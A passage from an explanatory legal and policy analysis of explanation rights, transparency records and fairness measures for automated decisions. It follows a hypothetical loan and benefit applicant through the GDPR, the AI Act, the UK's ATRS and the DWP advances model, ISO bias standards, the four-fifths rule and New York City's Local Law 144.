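The bank could also tell her the smallest change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Dividing the missing 0.7 points by the weight for income gives 0.35, so slightly more than 350 euros of extra monthly income would have been enough, as would about 17 more months in her job. Paying off all her debts would not have been enough, because it adds only 0.4 points.

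Which change is smallest depends on how one compares euros with months. Relative to her recorded figures, the increase in income is 22 per cent and the increase in time is 140 per cent, so the bank would probably mention only the income. Elena would then know how close she came, which the table of factors does not show unless the bank compares her with someone at the cut-off. But she would not learn that the system marks people down for having started a job recently, which she would need to know to argue that it treats people on short contracts unfairly.

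The suggested change may also be bad advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that one action can change several factors at once. If Elena moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job falls to zero and she loses half a point, so she needs over 600 euros more a month instead of 350.

Suppose, as before, that Elena earns 2,000 euros but the system read her income as 1,600. If the bank tells her only that she needed 350 euros more, she may conclude that it wants 2,350. If the letter gives both the income she needed, just over 1,950, and the 1,600 the bank recorded, she can see the mistake immediately. The recorded figure is therefore the most useful item in the letter, although it does not explain the model.

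She would not learn from either explanation why a year in the same job is worth half a point, or whether it predicts repayment. With neural networks, a further problem is that explanation methods only approximate the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often differ on which factors mattered for the same decision.

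### The right under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The request is normally free, and the company has a month to answer, which it can extend by two more in complicated cases. The regulation does not define "meaningful", but the Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

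The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In 2019, a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately justified withholding it. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city considered that the agency had disclosed enough. CK appealed, and a Vienna court referred questions to the Court of Justice.

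The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to produce the credit profile. The agency had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, because people need the explanation to contest the decision. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. However, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual that Elena's bank could offer her.

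The words "actually applied" also exclude some explanations that TS 6254 allows. If the bank gives Elena a plausible reason that played no part in her score, that is an explanation in ISO/IEC's sense, but it does not tell her which principles the bank applied. The Court still requires a simplified explanation, but it must describe the real decision.

The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides on access by weighing the interests in the individual case. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. Elena's bank therefore cannot withhold the information simply by citing a confidentiality clause in its contract with the software company.

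Companies do risk revealing their models when they explain decisions. If the bank tells Elena that either 350 euros more in monthly income or 1.4 more years in her job would have made the difference, she can work out that 1,000 euros of monthly income counts as much as four years in a job. A competitor could reconstruct the three-factor model from a few such letters. Reconstructing a neural network would take far more, so this risk is a weak reason to refuse one applicant an explanation.

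Article 15(1)(h) is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may reply that a loan officer made the final decision. The Court had already limited this defence in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Elena should keep her right if the loan officer routinely follows the score.

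If the bank does not answer, she can complain to the data protection authority or sue the bank herself. None of the standards discussed so far gives her this private right of action. She can also have wrong data corrected and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach. These remedies do not guarantee her the loan, and they can be slow. CK was still arguing about the content of the explanation more than five years after winning in the federal court.

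Elena may have a stronger right as a borrower. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can request a clear explanation, give her own view and have a person review the decision. These rights apply even if the decision is only partly automated. Elena's position depends on how her country has implemented the directive in national law.

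### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. An affected person can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and hiring.

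Article 86 also applies when a person takes the decision with the help of a system's output, which closes a gap in the GDPR. A recruiter who reads an AI ranking, interviews three candidates and rejects one has not taken a fully automated decision, but the rejected candidate could still ask what part the ranking played. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably matter more to job applicants than to borrowers like Elena.

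Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in the AI Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, which the original law made applicable from 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules leaves it unclear whether that date still holds. An applicant could argue that the right already exists because the list of high-risk uses is in the Act. A deployer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the rules that classify it apply. An affected person can therefore safely rely on the right only from 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules start for the listed uses.

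Article 86 of the AI Act also carries weaker sanctions than the GDPR's right of access. Breaches of the right of access can lead to fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's list of fines for specific breaches does not include Article 86, so national law determines the penalty. The Act also has no rules on compensation, although anyone may complain to a supervisory authority.

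### Does the right need the standards?

The right to an explanation does not depend on explainability standards, and Elena could demand the same explanation if TS 6254 did not exist. The Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* six months before TS 6254 appeared, and it derived its test from the wording and purpose of the GDPR. A company that follows an explainability standard is not presumed to comply with the GDPR.

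It is harder to judge whether the explanation Elena receives is good. A judge can see whether a letter is readable, but not whether it describes what the model did. TS 6254 uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well the results an explanation leads one to expect match the system's actual decisions. Suppose the bank tells Elena that it refuses applicants who earn less than 1,950 euros. An expert could apply that rule to 200 similar applications. If it predicts the system's decision in 190 of them, the explanation is 95 per cent accurate for that group. If it predicts only 120, the bank has probably left out something important.

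The definition sets no threshold, so the court would still have to decide how much accuracy is enough. But the expert would have a recognised concept to work with, and the bank could not easily dismiss it as the applicant's invention. The taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 could also help a lawyer who does not know what documentation exists for an AI system, by serving as a checklist when asking a court to order disclosure.

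Relying on standards to define the terms also carries a risk. ISO/IEC intends TS 6254 to help organisations comply with legal requirements on explanation, and a bank could cite its use of a listed method as proof that it has complied. A court that accepted this would let the bank pass off a justification as a rationale. Standards are useful for testing the bank's explanation against the model, but whether that explanation is meaningful to Elena remains a legal question.

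### Whether explanations help people find errors

The GDPR gives people an explanation so that they can contest a decision, which assumes that an explanation helps them notice when something is wrong. Experiments give limited support for this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested it with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see the model's factors and weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

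Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues asked people to classify product reviews and answer law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. SC 42 was aware of such problems and included an annex on concerns and limitations in the draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254, with headings on misinterpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload.

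Explanations help more when people can easily check what they are told. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind trust when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze alone. In their review of earlier studies, *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue that explanations rarely improve decisions because most do not let people verify the answer.

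These experiments concern people who use AI advice, whereas Elena is a loan applicant. She cannot judge whether half a point per year of employment is a good weight, but she knows her own income better than the loan officer does. The nearest evidence for people in her position comes from credit reports. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers went through their credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26 per cent found at least one potentially important error. After disputes, the credit agencies changed the reports of about 21 per cent of all participants, and the credit scores of about 13 per cent changed. The participants had more help than most applicants would get, so the figures show what people can find under good conditions.

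Studies that do cover affected people often measure how fair a process seems to them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues (2023) presented 267 people with an imaginary loan decision. Participants who received an explanation rated the information they got as fairer, and those who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer. The study did not test whether participants could find an error. An applicant may be satisfied with a well-written letter explaining a decision based on the wrong income, especially if the letter leaves out the figure.

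The evidence favours sending Elena a short letter that lists the data recorded about her, the factors that counted against her and the change that would have got her the loan. She can obtain the data by using her general right of access under the GDPR in the same request. The bank holds all three figures it used, and listing them would reveal only which factors the software company's model considers.

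## The United Kingdom's standard for public records of government algorithms

Elena can ask for an explanation of an automated decision only if she suspects that a system played a part in it. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) deals with the earlier problem of knowing that a system was used. It is a template that public bodies fill in and publish, with one record for each algorithmic tool. The government wrote it, and its own Data Standards Authority endorsed it. It is not a technical standard like those of ISO or CEN, because no recognised standards body agreed it.

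The Central Digital and Data Office launched the standard as a voluntary scheme on 29 November 2021. Its *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) describes the aim as communicating clearly how public bodies reach decisions and what role algorithms play. In 2024, the government instructed its departments to follow the standard but did not make it law.

### What a record contains

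A record has two tiers. The first briefly summarises what the tool does. The second covers who owns and supplies the tool, why the organisation uses it, how staff act on its output, how people can appeal, which model and data it uses, and what risks the organisation has assessed. ISO/IEC 12792 lets an organisation choose how much to disclose, whereas the ATRS sets the fields in advance.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. The duty starts when the tool reaches its pilot stage. A model that scores benefit applicants needs a record, but one that forecasts total demand for a service does not. Software that reads handwriting needs no record when it is used in an archive, but the same software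 needs one if a department uses it on application forms, because an applicant with unusual handwriting could lose out.

The policy covers government departments, as well as agencies and other arm's-length bodies that serve the public. Councils and the rest of the public sector are only encouraged to take part.

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request information from a public body. Officials publish whatever they would release if someone requested the complete record under the Act. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. A record therefore need not reveal more than a successful request would, but people can find it without already knowing about the tool.

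### A mandate without a law

The government announced the mandate on 6 February 2024. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray called it "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement". He said the government enforces it through spending controls, so a team that wants money for a tool within the mandate's scope must commit to publishing a record before receiving it.

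The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. It requires a team to explain how it will comply if its request has a high risk rating or needs central approval. A team that answers "no" must give its reasons, but its request is not automatically rejected. The government may have tightened the practice since then. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it told Parliament that officials now check compliance for all AI spending above certain thresholds. Even on the minister's account, a team only has to promise a record, and the check does not cover a tool that is already running and needs no new money.

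A department that publishes nothing therefore faces questions about its next budget, but no fine. An affected person has no private right to sue over the missing record. They could try judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, because English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Winning might produce the record, but it would not reverse the decision about the person.

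### How many records, and how many tools

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| Late 2024 | 9 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| April 2025 | 55 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | More than 70 |
| Undated, after July 2025 | 136 |

Both May figures come from *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), by the Government Digital Service, which now runs the standard. The service counted 59 records and had added 53 of them in the previous twelve months, which leaves about six from the first two and a half years. The news site Tech Monitor reported the count of nine. The January figure comes from *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending. The April count comes from Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), and the July count from a minister's answer reproduced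 in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

The highest figure is from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which collected every record on the government's website and found 73 public bodies among them. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister put the total at "over 36" in November 2025, about half the figure Parliament had heard in July. He was probably using an older or narrower count.

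The total number of records is also a poor measure of openness about important decisions. In the government's repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, a mortgage repayment calculator counts as one record, and so does each tool that assesses the risk of reoffending.

It is harder to say how many records there should be. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, surveyed 87 public bodies for a March 2024 report. According to the Public Accounts Committee, 37 per cent of them, about 32 bodies, had already deployed AI, and the auditors found that the standard was not widely used. In late 2024, Tech Monitor compared the nine official records with at least 55 automated tools that public authorities were known to use. By April 2025 there were also 55 records, but the match is a coincidence, since at least one prominent benefits tool was still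 missing.

No complete count exists to compare with the later figures. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use across departments. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that departments met a target of publishing records for all their identified tools by the end of 2025, and describes the result as "a full picture" of central government services. That description is too strong, because the target covered only tools identified by March 2025 and left out arm's-length bodies, and each organisation had drawn up its own list. A tool that a department overlooked, or introduced in summer 2025, would not count as missing.

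### Was it only a slow start?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the standard, defended the low numbers before the Public Accounts Committee in January 2025. It agreed that departments should publish more, but said the pace had increased and would keep increasing over the coming year.

The forecast was right, since the number of records at least doubled within six months. Publication also rose only after the government made the standard mandatory, but the rise was slow to start. Ten months after the announcement, the register had grown by only a few records, and Tech Monitor cited the *Guardian*'s finding that no Whitehall department had registered a tool under the mandate. The total then rose from 9 to 59 in about five months.

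Departments had some excuse for the delay. The Government Digital Service rolled out the mandate in phases from March 2024, and each organisation first had to find out which tools it had. The policy defining the scope appeared only on 17 December 2024. However, the government set this timetable itself, after more than two years of voluntary use in which it could have settled the definitions.

The dates are also consistent with departments responding to criticism. The surge began within weeks of the *Guardian*'s finding. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported ten new records on 28 January, two days before officials appeared in front of the committee. The scope policy, the press coverage and the MPs' scrutiny all came within about two months of each other, so their effects can't be separated using these figures.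 The figures do show that the February 2024 instruction achieved little by itself for most of a year.

### The record for Universal Credit advances

Suppose Elena moves to Leeds, loses her job and claims Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. She cannot pay her rent before the first payment arrives, so she asks for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to estimate how likely such a request is to be fraudulent.

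Elena can learn how the process works from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published on 16 December 2025. The department built the model from the outcomes of earlier requests. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. If the employee declines, Elena can apply again, and her main claim continues separately. She can also appeal in the usual way, but decisions that involve the model have no special procedure.

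Elena cannot find out whether the model flagged her. The department mixes high-risk requests with a control group and does not tell employees which are which, or even that the model made the referral. This is a sensible precaution, because an employee who saw a high score might look for reasons to refuse. But it also means the employee who turns her down does not know whether the model played a part.

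The department withholds 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. They include the model's name, its architecture, how often the department uses it, and eight of the nine fields on the data used to develop it (the ninth is a link). The department has good reason to hide which details of a claim raise the score, since fraudsters could change their answers, but it is less clear how the model's name or the quantity of its training data would help them. Outside sources give some information on usage. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, says the model profiled around one million people in a year. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model's flags lead to about 2,300 rejections a year.

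Elena would find the most useful information by following the link to a fairness assessment that the department had published that July. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model refers people from different groups and how often employees then refuse them. Non-UK nationals like Elena were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, but about equally likely to be refused once referred.

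Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 UK nationals and employees refuse half of them. The other 10 go through a check and then get their money. With the published ratios, the model would refer about 45 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals. Employees would refuse about 22, and 23 would go through a check that found nothing wrong. The department points out that such a check typically does little harm because the median delay for approved requests was one day, but the median does not show how long the longest delays were.

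The assessment has two larger weaknesses. The department counts a referral as correct whenever the employee refuses the advance, so if the employee wrongly refuses Elena, that counts as a success for the model. The department also tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. Even so, the age results showed a problem, because people aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal.

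The department promised to retrain the model. Five months later, it wrote in the record that it retrains the model when an assessment finds disparities, but it did not say whether it had done so this time. It also repeated its conclusion that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination".

### What came out by other routes

BBC News' *Universal Credit* reported in 2023 that the department had been using the algorithm since 2022. The record therefore appeared about three years after the algorithm came into use and 22 months after the mandate. Until then, the public learned almost everything it knew about the algorithm from other sources.

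The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had sent many freedom of information requests about automation in Universal Credit, but the department had refused to give details. The charity's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* recounts that the department first confirmed the model's existence in its annual accounts. The department later reported that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns. It withheld the results, arguing that they would help fraudsters understand the model, according to the charity's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

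In late 2024, the charity obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it contained "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model had no ATRS record at the time. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025) shows that when an MP asked for one the following spring, a minister replied that the department was still finalising its records.

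The fairness assessment that Elena can now read also originated outside the standard. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, the Public Accounts Committee used the charity's evidence in a report on the department, which then committed to publishing its analysis of bias. The department released figures of the kind it had once called too dangerous to publish, and it still runs the model. This is a reason to be sceptical of the department's first answer about the 17 withheld fields.

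Others have turned to the courts. In August 2024, the Work Rights Centre, a charity, sent the department a formal letter, a step that precedes judicial review. In the letter, published by Public Law Project (2024), the charity argues that the department acts unlawfully when it uses automation to suspend Universal Credit payments or sort requests for advances. Big Brother Watch also took the department to court to force more transparency, and says it received some further information. Someone waiting for rent money does not have the lawyers or the months of preparation that such cases need.

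Few applicants would read a record. The Open Government Partnership, which promotes open government internationally, describes research in which members of the public said they might not look for this information themselves but wanted specialists to scrutinise it for them. One such specialist, the IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, has since looked into the Advances model and was "assured" that the department had acted to identify and reduce possible inequalities. It drew on the fairness assessment and on the existence of the ATRS record. Both are the department's own descriptions of its model, so the watchdog's conclusion depends heavily on how far it could question them.

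If Elena suspects that the model flagged her, she can ask the department for the personal data it holds about her. She can also request any withheld field under the Freedom of Information Act and take a refusal to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. The ATRS policy contains no such appeal, although its exemptions come from the same Act.

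## Fairness: the bias standards and New York City's hiring audits

The Universal Credit model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, though apparently with about equal accuracy. It could count as fair if judged by the accuracy of its referrals, but not by the number of needless checks each group faced.

SC 42 has published catalogues of such comparisons, and a New York City law requires employers to publish one of them for their hiring software. Neither the catalogues nor the law limits how large the difference between groups may be. An applicant in the United States who suspects discrimination can sue under much older laws, without relying on either.

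### The ISO documents on bias

SC 42's technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, 2021), traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. CEN and CENELEC adopted the report in 2023.

Suppose a company trains software to rank job applicants, using ten years of its own hiring records. If its recruiters preferred people like themselves, which ISO/IEC lists as in-group bias, the records contain that preference. If few women applied, the software has little data about women. The company also needs a label for each past employee, such as "performed well". If the labels come from managers' ratings, the software learns to predict any prejudice in those ratings too. An engineer may add a feature such as years of work without a gap, which marks down people who stayed at home with small children. Recruiters may also trust the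 ranking more than they should (automation bias).

The ISO/IEC technical report also covers how to treat bias from the planning stage of a system onwards. Its planning topics include experts from other disciplines, stakeholders, and acceptance criteria. A limit on differences between groups would belong among those criteria, but a technical report cannot make anyone set one.

ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 is a technical specification on treating bias in two common tasks, classification and regression. Classification sorts people into categories, such as "invite" and "reject". Regression predicts a number, such as how much an applicant would sell in a year. Engineers can generally treat bias at three points. Before training, they can give more weight to records from an underrepresented group. During training, they can penalise the model for differences between groups. After training, they can change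 how the company uses the scores, for example by setting a lower cut-off for one group.

Some of these treatments can be illegal. Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. An engineer who correctly applies a well-known technique could therefore cause the employer to break discrimination law.

The specification does not settle which disparities are unfair. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that TS 12791 and a European report on data quality both avoid addressing that question directly. They consider the question politically sensitive and hard for an international body to agree on. It also has a mathematical side that agreement would not remove.

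### Why no standard can simply demand fairness

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a large employer, and software selects whom to interview. In group A, 500 applicants could do the job well, and in group B, 200 could. The software company promises that, in each group, the software will select 80 per cent of the suitable applicants (the detection rate) and 80 per cent of those it selects will be suitable (the precision).

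In group A, the software selects 400 of the 500 suitable people. Because they have to make up 80 per cent of everyone it selects, it also selects 100 of the 500 unsuitable applicants, or 20 per cent. In group B, it selects 160 of the 200 suitable people and, by the same rule, 40 of the 800 unsuitable applicants, or 5 per cent.

These two percentages are the false positive rates. If p is the share of suitable people in a group, the general formula is

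false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate.

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). When precision and the detection rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if p is also the same or the software never selects an unsuitable person.

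ISO/IEC's report describes several fairness measures, each of which compares different rates. The table applies them to the example and adds precision.

| Measure | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equality of opportunity | Detection rate | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 20% | 5% | No |
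| Equalized odds | Detection rate and false positive rate | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |
| Equal precision | Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% | Yes |

The software company can truthfully advertise that its software is equal by two measures, even though it fails on three others. Better engineering would reduce the errors but would not make the software fair by every measure, because even software that made no errors would select 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

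Equal selection also causes errors in both groups. To select 35 per cent of each group, the software would have to pick 350 people from group B, where only 200 are suitable. At least 150 of those selected would be unsuitable, so precision in group B could not exceed 57 per cent. In group A, the software would have to leave out at least 150 suitable people.

Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the right choice depends on how mistakes affect people. In this example, a false positive gives an interview to someone who will probably not get the job, and overlooking a suitable applicant is the more serious mistake. In a fraud check, a false positive delays an innocent person's money, which is a good reason to compare false positive rates there.

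The choice also depends on whether p is reliable. The employer has to infer who is suitable from evidence such as whom managers rated highly in the past. If group B had 500 suitable applicants but prejudiced managers would have recognised only 200 of them, every figure in the table would stay the same. The software would meet the promised detection rate while missing at least 300 people who could do the job. Someone who distrusts the ratings has a strong argument for demographic parity, because it is the only measure in the table that does not depend on them.

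As with robustness thresholds, a standards committee could sensibly choose a measure for one use but not for all. Davis and Schmidt add that standards bodies arguably lack the authority to settle such questions themselves, and that if they seek consensus among groups with opposed interests, they may never reach it. Legislatures and courts have that authority and already use it to decide which groups discrimination law protects. Where they don't specify a measure, the company that builds the system or the one that buys it makes the choice.

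### What the European draft leaves to the provider

The European draft prEN 18283 is more ambitious than the ISO documents because it will contain requirements and JTC 21 is writing it to support the AI Act. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design. Its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

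A definition of this kind is useful because a standard cannot treat every difference as a fault. A credit-scoring system, for example, has to distinguish people who will repay from people who will not. A written specification also gives an auditor something to test against. But the definition refers to what the provider and deployer want and does not mention the people they assess.

The software company behind Elena's loan refusal might specify that the system's accuracy must not differ by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. In the robustness example, the system was correct for 92 per cent of applicants with regular incomes and 85 per cent of those with irregular ones. This 7-point gap is larger than the company would allow between men and women, but the specification does not mention type of income.

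Suppose also that 60 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men who apply have irregular incomes. The system is then correct for 87.8 per cent of women and 90.6 per cent of men. The difference is 2.8 points, so the system meets its specification even though it is noticeably less accurate for Elena and others with irregular incomes.

The word "includes" in the scope leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the scope places the whole definition "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. A provider could not lawfully avoid that duty by leaving a protected group out of its specification. The specification matters more for people on short contracts, because EU law does not protect them against discrimination by lenders. They would have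 to show that the system indirectly disadvantages a protected group, such as women.

The scope also does not settle what happens if the two companies have different fairness goals. The provider may aim for equal accuracy while the bank wants equal approval rates, and the formula shows that one system often cannot achieve both.

The standard is not finished. DIN dates the start of the project to November 2024 and lists an English draft dated November 2026. Earlier in 2026, CEN-CENELEC described it as a harmonised standard still in development. If the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it would gain a presumption of conformity, but that presumption would not extend to equality law. An applicant could still bring a discrimination claim against a company that had followed the standard fully.

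### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to help employers use tests and other selection methods lawfully. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

If an employer selects 50 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women, the ratio is 30 / 50 = 0.6. This is below 0.8, so the agencies would normally see adverse impact. The software in the earlier example has an even lower ratio of 0.4, because it selects 20 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, although its precision and detection rates are the same for both.

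The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If 10 men and 10 women apply, and the employer selects 5 men and 3 women, the ratio is again 0.6. But if the employer chose 8 of the 20 applicants at random, it would select 3 or fewer women about 32 per cent of the time. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is the same, but the chance of randomly selecting 30 or fewer women is only about 0.3 per cent. The guidelines therefore make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

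The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. If 99 per cent of one group and 98 per cent of another pass a test, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.99, close to parity, even though members of the second group fail twice as often.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers and others challenged a drug test that used hair samples. A federal appeals court found initial evidence of disparate impact from a similar difference, roughly one percentage point, because the number of tests made chance an unlikely explanation. The city cited the four-fifths rule, but according to Maatman and Riley (2014), the court declined to rely on it and noted that other appeals courts had also played down its importance.

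Raghavan and Kim, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, conclude that developers are wrong to treat a ratio of 0.8 as proof of compliance. The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, and courts have generally refused to rely on it alone to decide whether a claimant has made an initial case. Raghavan and Kim also consider it a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones.

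The courts apply the law on disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court read this principle into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

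The four-fifths rule concerns only the first of these steps. A ratio of 0.6 or 0.9 does not show whether the employer has a good justification.

### Whether the guidelines still stand

In 2026, the US government began to dismantle the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, declared them unlawful. It argued that liability for statistical differences alone pushes employers to consider race when hiring. The opinion still described the guidelines as "in effect today", because withdrawing them requires a separate procedure.

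The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from the government's own hiring rules. The effective date was 31 July, and the change should have little practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. For them, the important agency is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The EEOC sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. By early December, the press had not reported a final rule.

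Even a final rule would leave disparate-impact claims in place, since an agency cannot repeal a statute. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), from the employment law firm Constangy, therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates.

The Justice Department's opinion could matter more than the loss of the four-fifths rule. Under the opinion, an employer would have to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed to be related to the job. The claimant would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective once cost is taken into account. Each of these points would help an employer accused over its hiring software. The opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind the courts, so judges may reject it. But applicants can no longer count on much help from those agencies.

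### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City instead requires employers to publish figures, but not to reach any particular result. The council passed this requirement as Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, called it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithmic systems for bias.

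N'dure (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, summarises the law's main duties. An employer that uses an automated tool to assess candidates living in the city must commission an independent audit every year and post a summary on its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines start at 500 dollars and can reach 1,500 dollars for later violations, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

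The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as under the four-fifths rule, but the city did not adopt that rule's threshold. An employer whose software selects women at 0.3 times the rate of men can publish that figure and keep using the software without breaching Local Law 144. The law also does not require ratios for age or disability.

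If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide most of a disparity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The audited impact ratio is 240 / 260, or 0.92. If the employer invites only the 50 people with the highest scores, and 40 of them are men, the impact ratio for invitations is 0.25.

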